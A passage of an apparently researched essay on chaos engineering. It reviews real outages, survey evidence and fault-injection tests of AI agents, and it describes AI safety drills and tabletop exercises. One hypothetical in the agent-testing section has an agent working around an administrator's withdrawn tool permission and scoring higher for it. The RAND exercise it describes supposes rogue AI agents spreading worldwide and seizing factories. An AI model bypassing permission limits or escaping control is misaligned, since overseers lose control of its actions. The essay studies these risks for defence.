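This time customers could use the website and API again within seven minutes, before anyone intervened. In November those services had been down for at least six hours. Restarting the equipment in the building took about 10 hours, compared with about 72 the first time. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024), in *Major data center power failure (again)*, acknowledge that analytics failed again, as expected, because Cloudflare had not finished moving that service. A few other services needed manual repairs.

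The two outages hit the same Cloudflare building with the same type of fault, five months apart, but much else had changed between them. Cloudflare had added servers and network capacity, moved its configuration databases to a redundant design, and tested their failover every week. In March, more than 100 databases switched over automatically. Most of the improvement probably came from this engineering, which could have been planned after the first outage without staging another. The log service is better evidence that the test itself helped. The February exercise found a flaw that the earlier work had missed, and in March the repaired service kept running in Oregon.

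### The day Facebook lost its backbone

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline shortly before noon US Eastern time and did not return until the evening. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the failure to the company's backbone, the worldwide network of cables that links its data centres. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check how much capacity was available disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

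A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites answer the DNS queries that direct phones and browsers to its servers. A site that cannot reach the data centres stops announcing itself to the rest of the internet, so that users go to a site that can. This is sensible when only one site loses its connection, but on 4 October they all lost their connections and withdrew at once. Nobody could find Facebook's servers, even though the DNS machines were still working. Amazon's fallback had failed in much the same way in about 2001.

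Maelstrom could not help because the small sites had no healthy data centre to send users to. Veeraraghavan and colleagues had written three years earlier that draining assumes a disaster affects only a fraction of the infrastructure. This is usually true of storms and earthquakes, and Facebook tried to make it true of software by releasing changes in one place at a time. The maintenance command bypassed that protection and affected the whole infrastructure.

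Some simple arithmetic shows why practising the loss of one data centre gives little protection against such an event. Let p be the fraction of time that one data centre is down, and q the fraction for a backbone that all of them share. Suppose there are n data centres, that they fail independently, and that any one could carry the whole load. The service is down when the backbone is down or when every data centre is, which happens for this fraction of the time:

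q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

With three data centres, p = 1% and q = 0.01%, the total risk of losing everything is about 0.0101%, and the backbone accounts for 99% of it. If better drills halved the downtime of each data centre, the company would have many fewer small incidents and its drills would go more and more smoothly. The chance of losing all three data centres together would fall by seven-eighths, but the total risk would fall by less than 1%.

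Facebook's engineers then had to repair the network without being able to use it. Their normal and backup connections to the data centres were down, and the loss of DNS had disabled many of the tools they used to investigate failures. The company sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook argued that this security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

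The storm drills helped once the backbone was working again. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring every service at once could have damaged electrical equipment or overloaded the caches. Facebook admitted that it had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone, but it had practised for years how to bring a data centre back carefully, and it credits the drills for a restart without another widespread failure.

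Facebook probably could not have rehearsed the whole event, because disconnecting the live backbone on purpose would have caused the same outage. It could have practised parts of the response, such as getting engineers into a building and letting them work there without DNS. Google's simulated earthquake had shown how often such plans fail. But this practice would have shortened the outage, not prevented it. Fred Cohen, a security researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, blamed the design, saying that "no single act should have this level of consequence."

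### Amazon in October 2025

A few months after Amazon ran thousands of fault-injection experiments for the 2025 sale, one of its regions had an outage of more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes the bug that started the outage and a recovery for which engineers had no procedure.

DynamoDB uses automatic software to keep its DNS records up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans, each in a separate data centre so that losing one does not stop the work. Late on 19 October, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and was then repeatedly delayed. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan. The first Enactor then overwrote the newer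 plan with its old one, relying on its outdated check. The second Enactor then deleted old plans, including the one now in use. DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer pointed to any machines, and the software could not repair the record.

Switching off one of the Enactors, as Chaos Monkey would, could not have revealed this bug, because it occurred only when one Enactor was slow at a particular moment while another was working quickly. Each of the three Enactors could run without the others, but they all edited the same record. This collision could not have happened with a single Enactor.

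Engineers repaired the record in under three hours, but most of the outage came after that. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, uses a program that keeps a lease on every physical server and must renew it every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired while it was down. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all. There were so many that leases timed out before it could finish renewing them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS reports that "this situation had no established operational recovery procedure". Engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting some of the machines worked. That stage took three hours, and the backlog it left caused further problems until the afternoon.

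The collapse closely resembles the one in 2015. In both, a brief disruption left many machines needing to renew something within a time limit, and their retries kept the system overloaded. After 2015, Amazon gave DynamoDB's directory more capacity, reduced how often servers queried it and allowed more time for responses. Ten years later, the same kind of failure appeared in a different service. Amazon has since said it is building tests of EC2's lease recovery to supplement its existing large-scale tests.

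Failover also caused problems. Some load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, marked new machines as unhealthy because the machines' network settings had not yet arrived. Automatic failover then removed working capacity until engineers turned it off. AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but customers still could not use it to report problems because a program that supplied account details was returning invalid answers. The site could bypass that program only if it returned nothing, so the site locked out legitimate users. Netflix had earlier had a similar problem when a service went missing from its directory.

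An outage report nearly always includes something that nobody had rehearsed, because engineers usually fix the problems that their drills reveal. We therefore can't conclude from such a report alone that a drill would have prevented the outage. A drill that made DynamoDB unavailable to EC2 for several hours might well have exposed the lease problem, but only with a very large number of servers. The collision between Enactors needed such particular timing that most drills would have missed it.

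### Changes that reach everywhere at once

Google had an outage on 12 June 2025 even though it had released the faulty software gradually, one region at a time. The new code, which checked customers' usage limits, ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the release. Willison (2025) quotes Google's admission that the failing code "was never exercised during this rollout". Two weeks later someone made that kind of change in data shared across Google's regions, and the code failed because it lacked proper error handling, the kind of bug Yuan and colleagues describe. Running the code once in a test would have taken less work than any drill, and a drill that removed servers or whole regions would not have run it.

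Cloudflare, which had coped well with its second power failure, had global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. The first began with a faulty data file and the second with a change to a setting, and Cloudflare sent both to its whole network immediately. Its experience with losing a building helped little, because the errors reached every building. The outages also showed that too few employees could get into essential systems in an emergency. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so a failure of those products can lock out the engineers who need to fix them.

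Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes two kinds of remedy. Engineers created other ways to log in to 18 essential services, and more than 200 people practised using them on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare also began releasing most configuration changes in stages instead of everywhere at once, watching for problems and reversing bad changes automatically. The drill should shorten the next global outage, and the staged releases should keep many potential global outages small. The staged releases are probably worth more for failures of this kind, because they keep part of the system healthy, which draining and failover require.

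Some shared weaknesses appear only under heavy load. On 12 November 2026, an outage that lasted just over 30 hours began in Microsoft 365 email and spread to Teams and other products. According to Microsoft's explanation, as relayed in Resilient Innovations' *Why failover testing matters* (2026), a network upgrade had introduced a bug on one path, but the bug had no effect until routine maintenance sent traffic that way. Connection requests then piled up until the servers stopped accepting new ones. Resilient Innovations, which has an interest in promoting failover tests, argues that they find such faults. A test with a few users would have missed this one, because failover tests can find such faults only if they put enough traffic on the backup path.

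*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, not attacks. Engineers can imitate many of these faults, at least in one place. In June 2026, Meta gave an example of how much it helps when a fault that could have spread everywhere stays in one place.

*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar et al., 2026) describes a bug in the scheduler, the software that starts and stops Meta's programs. The scheduler began to shut down programs that should have kept running, including the small database that held its own records. The scheduler then stopped too, so engineers could no longer use it to undo the change. A separate scheduler was supposed to run that database to avoid this circular dependency. Meta had tools to detect circular dependencies, but they had not detected this one.

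Because Meta had released the change in stages, it affected only one data centre. Engineers drained that data centre as they had in many exercises, and most users had only a short interruption. They then started the scheduler with a recovery tool that they had tested beforehand and that works when no scheduler is running. Lopreiato and colleagues believe that the incident would otherwise have been much worse. Automatic checks had kept the tool in working order, but large outages were so rare that few engineers had used it under pressure. The team now holds regular, compulsory drills with it.

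## Surveys and reviews of whether the practice reduces outages

Unlike an account of one company's outages, a survey can compare many organisations to see whether those that inject faults generally have fewer or shorter outages than those that do not. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that studies how companies build and run software, asked about failure drills in 2019, and Gremlin asked about chaos engineering in 2021. Both reported that organisations that test have better availability, which normally means the share of time a service is working, but neither result is good evidence that the testing caused the difference.

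### Who disrupts production

DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) uses answers from almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers. It sorts their teams into four groups, from low to elite, by how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes cause problems, and how quickly they restore service after an incident. The typical elite team restores service within an hour, while the typical low performer takes between a week and a month. The table shows what percentage of people in each group said their organisation ran each kind of test.

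| Kind of test | Low | Medium | High | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application failover | 25% | 46% | 41% | 49% |
| Infrastructure failover, such as losing a data centre | 27% | 43% | 34% | 38% |
| Simulations that disrupt a realistic test system | 18% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Simulations that disrupt production | 18% | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Automated, regular disruption of production | 9% | 8% | 7% | 9% |

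The last two rows come closest to chaos engineering as Netflix defines it, and elite teams did no more of it than low performers. The share who disrupt production was 5 percentage points higher among low performers, but that difference is probably due to chance. Low performers made up about 12% of the sample and elite teams 20%, or roughly 120 and 200 people. With groups of that size, the typical chance difference is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 120 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 200), or about 4 points. Elite teams did rehearse application failover more, and that 24-point gap is far too large to be explained by chance.

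DORA also found that organisations that run disaster recovery tests are more likely to have high availability, but did not say by how much. The tests were simulations that disrupt production and the two kinds of failover. Only 40% of respondents ran any of them at least once a year.

DORA also defined "availability" in an unusual way. According to its *Survey Questions*, respondents rated four statements about their main service: that they knew its recent availability, that it had clear targets, that the team had met them, and that the team made improvements after missing them. Only the third concerns whether the service stayed up, and the answer depends on the target. A team that achieves 99.5% against a target of 99% can agree with it despite about 44 hours of downtime a year, while a team that achieves 99.98% against a target of 99.99% cannot, despite less than two hours.

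The other three statements describe careful management, and carefully managed teams probably test their recovery plans too, so we would expect this correlation even if the tests had no effect. The same applies to DORA's finding that organisations that act on the lessons of their exercises are 1.4 times as likely to be elite. DORA's questions for 2018 did not cover these tests, so no one can check whether teams improved after they began testing.

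### The tool seller's survey

Gremlin's *State of Chaos Engineering* (2021) combines a survey of more than 400 people with data from the company's own product. Gremlin benefits if the practice looks effective. About 60% of respondents had run at least one experiment, and about a third ran them in production. The main finding is that teams that frequently run experiments have availability above 99.9%, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. In a press release about the report, Gremlin instead gave availability of 99.99% or higher, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year, and more than 500 responses.

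Tunguz, an investor, reports from Gremlin's chart that 82% of respondents who ran experiments regularly had availability of at least 99%, compared with 87% of those who ran them twice a month and 92% of those who ran them daily. The trend is modest and the standard is low, since 99% availability allows more than three and a half days of downtime a year. Without the size of each group, readers can't tell whether the trend is more than chance.

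Tunguz also reports that half of the companies running experiments typically fixed a problem within a day, compared with under 30% of the others. These figures conflict with Gremlin's report that 60% of all respondents to the same survey did so within 12 hours. If 60% of respondents had run an experiment, at most 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42% of all respondents could have fixed problems within a day. Either one of the figures is wrong or they cover different groups of respondents.

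Other explanations for high availability also fit Gremlin's own data. The group with the best availability more often used load balancers, backups, gradual software releases, health checks and spare capacity that switches on automatically, any of which could have prevented outages without chaos experiments. InfoQ's *Gremlin Releases State of Chaos Engineering 2021 Report* (2021) reports that 77% of respondents with availability above 99.9% used load balancers and 51% released software gradually.

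When Gremlin asked people what they had gained from chaos engineering, the most common answers were higher availability and faster repairs. Users gave similar answers in Gartner's *Chaos Engineering Adoption*, where 50% named faster recovery as a main benefit and 46% named finding weaknesses. These are users' opinions, and people who have argued for a programme at work are likely to think well of it. Kolton Andrus, Gremlin's chief executive, makes the boldest claim, writing that the tools he helped to build at Netflix resulted in "another nine of availability", which means a tenfold reduction in downtime. He gives no figures, and Netflix was also improving its failover between regions in those years.

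### Why adopters would look better anyway

An invented example shows how large a misleading difference can be. Suppose there are 100 strong engineering teams with two outages a year each and 100 weak teams with six each, and that chaos engineering has no effect at all. If 70 of the strong teams adopt it and 20 of the weak ones do, the averages are:

- adopters: (70 × 2 + 20 × 6) / 90 ≈ 2.9 outages a year
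- the rest: (30 × 2 + 80 × 6) / 110 ≈ 4.9 outages a year

In a survey, adopters would have about 40% fewer outages, a larger difference than many real effects produce. Comparing strong teams only with other strong teams would remove this difference, but a researcher would need a good measure of team strength.

The method's own rules make this worse. Netflix and Google bar teams from experimenting on systems they expect to fail, so the systems tested will be sturdier than average whether or not the experiments help. Fear has a similar effect, because people with fragile systems have the most reason to worry. More than 10% of Gremlin's respondents said worry that something might go wrong held them back.

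Other biases make the practice look worse than it is. Chaos engineering requires good monitoring, and a team with good monitoring will record short outages that another team never notices. Company size could bias the results in either direction. In Gremlin's survey, 54% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had never run an experiment, compared with 34.5% of those with more than 10,000. Large companies can afford more spare equipment, but DORA found that companies with over 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones.

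Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems but adds another. Companies often start rehearsing after a bad year or a near miss, as Facebook did after Hurricane Sandy. A company that averages four serious outages a year might have eight in one year by bad luck, start a chaos engineering programme, and have four the next year. The programme would seem to have halved the number of outages even if the company had only returned to its average.

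Publication is another source of bias, since people seldom write about experiments that find nothing. The surveys probably also miss companies that tried the practice and gave up. DORA's *Accelerate* (2018) explains that its researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. This probably limited the sample to teams already familiar with DevOps.

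### What the literature reviews counted

A review of many studies can make one company's good luck matter less, but only if the studies measured outages. *Chaos Engineering: A Multi-Vocal Literature Review* by Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) is the broadest review so far. It is "multi-vocal" because it covers practitioners' writing, such as blogs and white papers, as well as academic work. The reviewers narrowed 1,481 search results from four academic databases to 47, then added two papers from Google Scholar and 47 practitioner sources, for a total of 96 published between January 2016 and April 2024.

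Owotogbe and colleagues asked how people define chaos engineering, which problems it is meant to solve, which tools exist and how people evaluate them, but not whether organisations that use it have fewer outages. They list 11 qualities that a good chaos engineering platform needs, with ways to measure each. Sixteen sources discuss recoverability, with measures such as the average time to repair a fault. Only four discuss effectiveness, which they measure by the number of unknown faults revealed and the success rate of the tests. The number of faults revealed is weak evidence about outages, because tests will reveal more faults in a badly written system than in a good one, and some of those faults would never have caused any trouble.

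The reviewers accepted a practitioner source if it met enough of six criteria about the publisher's credibility, the author's expertise and connections, the clarity of its aim and its date. None of the criteria covers whether the publisher sells a chaos engineering tool. These criteria are reasonable for a catalogue of tools and practices, but sources selected this way are weak support for claims about benefits.

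*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* asks which general concepts drive chaos engineering. It does not measure efficacy, although its subtitle includes "Usage and Efficacy". Fossati and colleagues collected 450 search results, kept 50 practitioner sources, and sorted their contents into ten concepts, such as running experiments in production and containing the impact. Vendors' websites supplied 32 of the sources, and one of the criteria for including a source was that its publisher sold chaos engineering tools. The review is a useful guide to what practitioners recommend, but the vendors share a commercial interest in the practice, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 32 independent sources would be.

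### Putting a price on outages that did not happen

Companies still have to decide whether to pay for a programme. In *The Business Case for Chaos Engineering* (2018), Tucker and other Netflix engineers proposed an equation for the return on investment. The IEEE Computer Society's summary describes two direct costs: the team, which at Netflix was four full-time engineers, and the harm that experiments do, including the cost of repairing it. The engineers expect this harm to be orders of magnitude smaller than the outages it prevents. Steadybit's *Is Chaos Engineering Worth It?*, from another company that sells these tools, gives a formula with the same costs:

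return = (cost of prevented outages − harm − effort) / (harm + effort)

Suppose a company spends $1.2 million a year on four engineers, its experiments do $100,000 of harm, and an average serious outage costs $500,000. These figures are invented. A real company could estimate its own, but it would have to guess how many outages it had prevented.

| Outages prevented in a year | Return |
|---|---|
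| 1 | −62% |
| 2 | −23% |
| 3 | +15% |
| 5 | +92% |
| 10 | +285% |

The programme pays for itself if it prevents 2.6 outages a year, but the company could not tell from its records whether it did. If there were ten serious outages in the year before the programme and seven in the first year with it, the fall of three would be weak evidence that the programme worked, because chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(10 + 7) ≈ 4 between two such years. The company could instead judge which past outages an experiment would have prevented, but the people best placed to do this usually run the programme and so have a stake in the answer.

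The cost of each outage is uncertain too. Gremlin's *Measuring the benefits of Chaos Engineering* concedes that it is hard enough to measure the cost of a real outage, "let alone measuring the cost of an outage that never happened". It suggests using similar past outages as a guide but warns that even these can mislead. Gremlin also suggests counting savings in engineers' time, because fixing a bug in production can cost up to 30 times as much as fixing it earlier. That saving applies only to experiments before release, since an experiment on a live system finds the bug in production.

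Rare disasters can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The programme in the example is worth its $1.3 million a year if it has at least a 13% chance each year of preventing a $10 million outage. So a company can sensibly pay for chaos engineering without proof that it works. But drills that remove one part of a system do little to prevent the costliest outages, such as Facebook's in 2021.

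### A trial that could settle it

DORA says it relies on surveys because "companies won't sacrifice profits to fit into control groups". Medical researchers use a design that largely avoids this objection, the stepped-wedge trial, in which everyone eventually receives the treatment, but in random order. To test chaos engineering this way, researchers would randomly assign services, rather than users as in ChAP.

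Several companies could pool 400 services and divide them at random into four groups of 100. No group would run experiments in the first quarter, and one more group would start in each of the next four quarters. In the second, third and fourth quarters, researchers could compare services with and without experiments at the same time, so a month with many Amazon cloud outages would affect both. Services that depend on one another should start together, because otherwise a repair to one could protect another that has not started.

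A fair trial would also need to give the waiting teams the same number of hours for reliability work, such as reading through their settings, which exposed several mistakes at Netflix. Otherwise, readers could mistake the benefits of extra attention for the benefits of fault injection. Outages caused by the experiments would have to count against the practice. People who do not know which services are taking part should decide what counts as a serious outage, and the companies should agree in advance to publish the result.

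The trial would need to be large. At the rate assumed earlier for Netflix, one serious outage per service every five years, the services without experiments would have about 30 outages over the three mixed quarters. If the practice halved outages, the services with experiments would have about 15, and the difference would be a little over twice what chance typically produces (√45 ≈ 6.7). If it prevented only a fifth of them, the services with experiments would have 24, and chance could easily explain the difference. Detecting an effect of that size would take roughly six times as many services, or 2,400.

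Because servers crash and connections slow down all the time, it would be easier to record what share of these real faults harmed customers than to count outages. Suppose each side of the trial had 2,000 such faults, and 100 of them harmed customers without the practice but only 60 with it. That difference of 40 is about three times what chance would typically produce (√160 ≈ 12.6). This measure would miss bugs that can cause harm without a broken machine, like the one that erased DynamoDB's address in 2025. But it would directly measure how often faults become failures, which chaos engineering is supposed to reduce.

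### A legal duty to test

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, also known as DORA, has applied to financial firms in the European Union since 17 January 2025 and, as Steadybit notes, requires them to test their resilience regularly. This duty is broader than fault injection, so a rise in testing under the Act would not necessarily mean a rise in chaos engineering.

The Act is also a poor substitute for a trial. It imposed testing and other duties on all these firms on the same day, leaving no similar group of EU firms exempt for comparison. Researchers could compare firms that tested thoroughly before 2025 with firms that had to start. If outages fell more among the new testers, that would be some evidence that testing helped, although those firms may also have had more room to improve. By December 2026, researchers had less than two years of outages to study, which is very little for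 events that may affect a given service once in five years.

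## Faults and emergencies staged around AI systems

Engineers can apply fault injection to AI most directly by breaking something around the model while leaving the model unchanged. This works because many AI systems are now agents, which are language models that act through tools. The tools are ordinary programs for jobs such as finding flights, editing a file or charging a card. The model writes a request that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. A surrounding program, the runtime, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer.

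A tester can put code between the runtime and the tools, much as Netflix put FIT between its services. The code can return an error, let a call time out, remove a tool, or impose a rate limit. It can also cut a reply short or supply data that is outdated, malformed or false. When several agents share a job, the tester can stop one or garble the messages between them.

When a call to Netflix's bookmark service fails, the calling program runs a fallback that somebody wrote in advance and that an engineer can read. An AI agent instead generates its response when the fault occurs. That response may differ from one run to the next, so testers have to run the same fault many times.

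In *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025), Joshua Owotogbe, who also led the broadest review of writing on chaos engineering, proposed applying the method to teams of LLM agents. The paper sets out a doctoral project due to finish in December 2028. It had no experimental results on agents, but other researchers have since produced some.

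Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, in 1,280 runs. In one part of the study, 15% to 20% of tool calls failed, with 80 runs for each type of fault. The agents completed 79 of the 80 runs when the only faults were timeouts, 78 with incomplete replies, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. That may be right, but the gap between five failed runs and one is only four, and chance alone typically produces a gap of about √(5 + 1) ≈ 2.4. The drop that Gupta emphasises most, from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from injecting faults. The models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far behind those of late 2026.

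Another reason the timeouts were easy to survive is that Gupta's program returns the timeout message instead of running the tool, so the agent can safely try again. After a real timeout, the tool may already have run, so trying again is not always safe.

### A payment that may have gone through

Suppose an agent is booking a trip. It has found a flight for €300, put a hold on the seat and called the payment tool. The payment company charges the card, but its reply never arrives, and after 30 seconds the runtime reports a timeout. The agent would have received the same message if the request had never reached the payment company. Trying again means the traveller pays €600, but giving up would leave the traveller without a ticket if the request had failed.

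The timeout message is the same whether or not the payment went through, so even a cleverer model cannot tell from it which happened. A fixed rule doesn't help much either. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 daily bookings time out at the payment step, 20 of them after the charge. An agent that always retries will charge those 20 travellers twice, and one that never retries will leave the other 80 without a ticket.

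The usual remedy is to make the payment idempotent, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect. The runtime gives the purchase a unique label and sends that label with every attempt, and the payment company charges only once per label. After a timeout, the runtime can also check with the company whether a charge with that label went through.

A test catches this problem only if it checks for it. Gupta's flight-booking test checks whether the reservation is confirmed in the right passenger's name, so an agent that had paid twice would pass.

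*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) staged the same fault with simulated alerts, support tickets and case records. Xu recorded 96 model responses in advance and replayed them through several versions of a runtime, some with more safeguards than others. In one set of trials, the action succeeded but the reply was lost or late. The three simplest versions each repeated the action in 66 out of 100 trials. The full version, which had labels, a durable record of every action and a check with the target system after a failure, never repeated it.

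The 66% depends on the mix of actions Xu chose, so it is not a rate to expect in practice. The simple versions always repeated actions that added an alert or updated a ticket, but never those that moved a case from one stage to the next, because the target system rejected a second identical move. No model was running during the trials, so they tested the software around an agent, not the agent's judgement about whether to retry.

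Xu's most useful result came from a version that kept the labels but left out the check after a failure. It produced no duplicates, but in all 199 completed trials it could not establish whether the action had happened. In the travel example, the card would be charged only once, but the agent still could not tell the traveller whether there was a ticket. The full version resolved every such case, but ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest version. It marked an action as finished only if it had saved evidence of it, so when Xu injected faults into that step, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

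### Faults without an error message

A timeout at least shows the agent that something went wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared faults that produce an error message with a quiet fault that does not. Six models worked through 24 tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel, in 1,920 runs. In most runs, a single tool call went wrong and later calls worked normally. For the quiet fault, the tool returned a believable but false result, for example a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

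Kraishan used another model to classify whether the agent's next message treated the result as a problem, and its labels matched a person's in 86% of a sample. Kraishan also compared the final state of each task with that of a run without faults.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
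| Tool removed | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| False value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

In the first row, two runs of the same model on the same task, with no fault in either, ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Without that baseline, a tester would have blamed every fault for differences that are mostly ordinary variation between runs. Removing a tool was the only fault that clearly made results worse.

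Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. If agents that miss a false value still report problems at that rate, the share d that detect it satisfies d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588, which gives d ≈ 0.44. By this rough estimate, agents missed more than half of the false values. The final states were barely affected, but this is limited reassurance, because a false value that an agent only reads changes what it tells the user, not the files or bookings that Kraishan compared.

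This is the agent equivalent of the computer with faulty memory that sent HDFS correctly formatted but false reports. Testers who followed Alvaro and Tymon's advice to concentrate on delays would miss it.

Models that reason at length before acting changed their plans more often after a fault than ordinary models did, but they detected fewer faults and recovered no more often. Telling models to check every result made no measurable difference either, though Kraishan tried this on only one pair of models. All six models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the distinction between faults with and without an error message is more likely to last.

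Kraishan found that 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the type of fault, included at least three consecutive calls to one tool after the fault, but the agents rarely sent an identical request each time. In the payment example, a label computed only from the wording of the request would therefore often change between attempts, and the payment company would treat the second attempt as a new purchase. The runtime has to assign the label once and keep it for every attempt.

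### Stopping one agent in a team

*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) borrowed from Chaos Monkey and stopped agents at random while a team of them was writing software. MetaGPT, an existing system that gives each agent a fixed role, completed 70.5% of the tasks normally and 7.4% when agents were being stopped. The paper's own system went from 75.3% to 71.1%. It attaches a monitor to every agent and replaces any agent that doesn't answer in time with a new one in the same role. It also replaces agents whose work repeatedly gets bad reviews from other agents.

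The monitors identified every agent that had stopped, but only 84% of those with garbled instructions and 82% of those with garbled output, so here too silent agents were easier to deal with than those that kept responding. Lee and colleagues designed their system for faults like these and tested it with a small 2025 model, so the comparison favours their system. Still, a team with no timeouts and no replacements will obviously do badly when its members disappear, and Netflix's engineers would recognise the fix of adding both.

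All these experiments used simulated tools or test systems. By Netflix's standards, they are tests on a copy rather than the live system, with the usual weaknesses of such tests. The caution is justified, because stopping a live experiment would not return money a traveller had already lost.

### A reliable agent can still have bad aims

These tests measure whether an agent finishes its task when its tools malfunction, not whether the model's aims are acceptable. A model that intended to defraud its users would also benefit from being good at recovering from timeouts, and its scores would not reveal that intent. Researchers study a model's aims with a different kind of test, which gives the model an opportunity to misbehave.

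The scoring can reward the wrong behaviour. Kraishan's agents were told to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, and a run counted as recovered only if it reached the same final state as a run without faults. If a tool disappeared because an administrator had withdrawn permission to use it, the agent should stop and report this, but an agent that found a way around the restriction would score higher. A benchmark meant to measure safety would need to include some faults for which stopping is the correct response.

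Fault injection is more useful for testing the barriers around a model. In another set of trials, Xu fed the runtimes 100 actions whose authorisation was invalid or out of date. The version that allowed actions by default carried out all of them, while those that refused by default blocked them all, and the simplest of these was no slower. Such a barrier works whatever the model's intentions, provided the model cannot get round it. Xu's trials could not test that condition because they used recorded responses.

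### Safety drills at an AI company

If the barriers fail, people have to respond, and they can rehearse that without making any model misbehave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised "safety drills" for fast-moving emergencies. An internal advisory group would call them, with a recommended minimum of one a year. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" and to test how the company's response would hold up against the pressures of its own business and culture, which was a franker aim than most drills at Amazon or Google had.

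The same document sets up a fast-track procedure that is worth drilling. If a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI's staff can ask the advisory group for a fast-track decision, which then goes to the company's leadership. In one of the document's example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective way of prompting a model and forecast that the next model will reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk within six months. Like recovery code, a fast-track procedure hardly ever runs. When Google simulated an earthquake, it found that everybody who could approve emergency changes was in the disaster zone, and an afternoon's drill could reveal a similar problem at OpenAI.

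The 2023 framework sets no pass mark for the drills and does not commit OpenAI to publishing their results, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the drills work. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of risk instead of four. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes stronger requirements for safeguards and clearer guidance on evaluation and governance. The stronger requirements do not show whether staff can carry them out quickly.

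The most valuable thing for an AI company to rehearse is probably withdrawing a model that customers are using. The company could send 1% of requests to an older model, watch for trouble, and then move the rest in steps, much as Facebook does when it drains a data centre. Facebook sends its users' requests to equally good data centres, but the AI company's customers would get a weaker model, so the exercise would test a fallback as well as a failover. It might reveal customers whose software works with only one model, or company monitoring tools that run on the model being withdrawn. Regular withdrawals might also discourage such dependence, as Google's planned Chubby outages do.

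### Officials in a simulated crisis

Governments and research institutes have mostly used tabletop exercises, in which people talk through their response to an invented crisis. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first such exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working out how they would share information after an attack involving an AI system. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Discussion is a sensible way to test a draft, because the participants can still change it. CISA's page lists the goals of the exercises but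 not what went wrong in them.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by the US research institute RAND, reports on four two-hour sessions in which a total of 50 participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, investigators establish that autonomous AI agents carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

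The participants' first difficulty was that the right response depended on who the attacker was. They wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but wanted its help to lock down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI. They could not easily do both, so they looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In every session they also wanted to shut down only the infected machines. They doubted that the government could do this, or even knew which machines were where. Some suggested that the off switches would have to be physical, since an attacker might control the software. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

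These findings depend heavily on the script. In RAND's scenario, the agents had already spread across the world's networks by the second half, so participants unsurprisingly thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The sessions are better evidence of what officials would argue about than of how likely such a crisis is. Girven, writing about the programme, counts 52 sessions in this format, using nine scenarios.

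*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. The ministers also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks because they had no independent way to check it.

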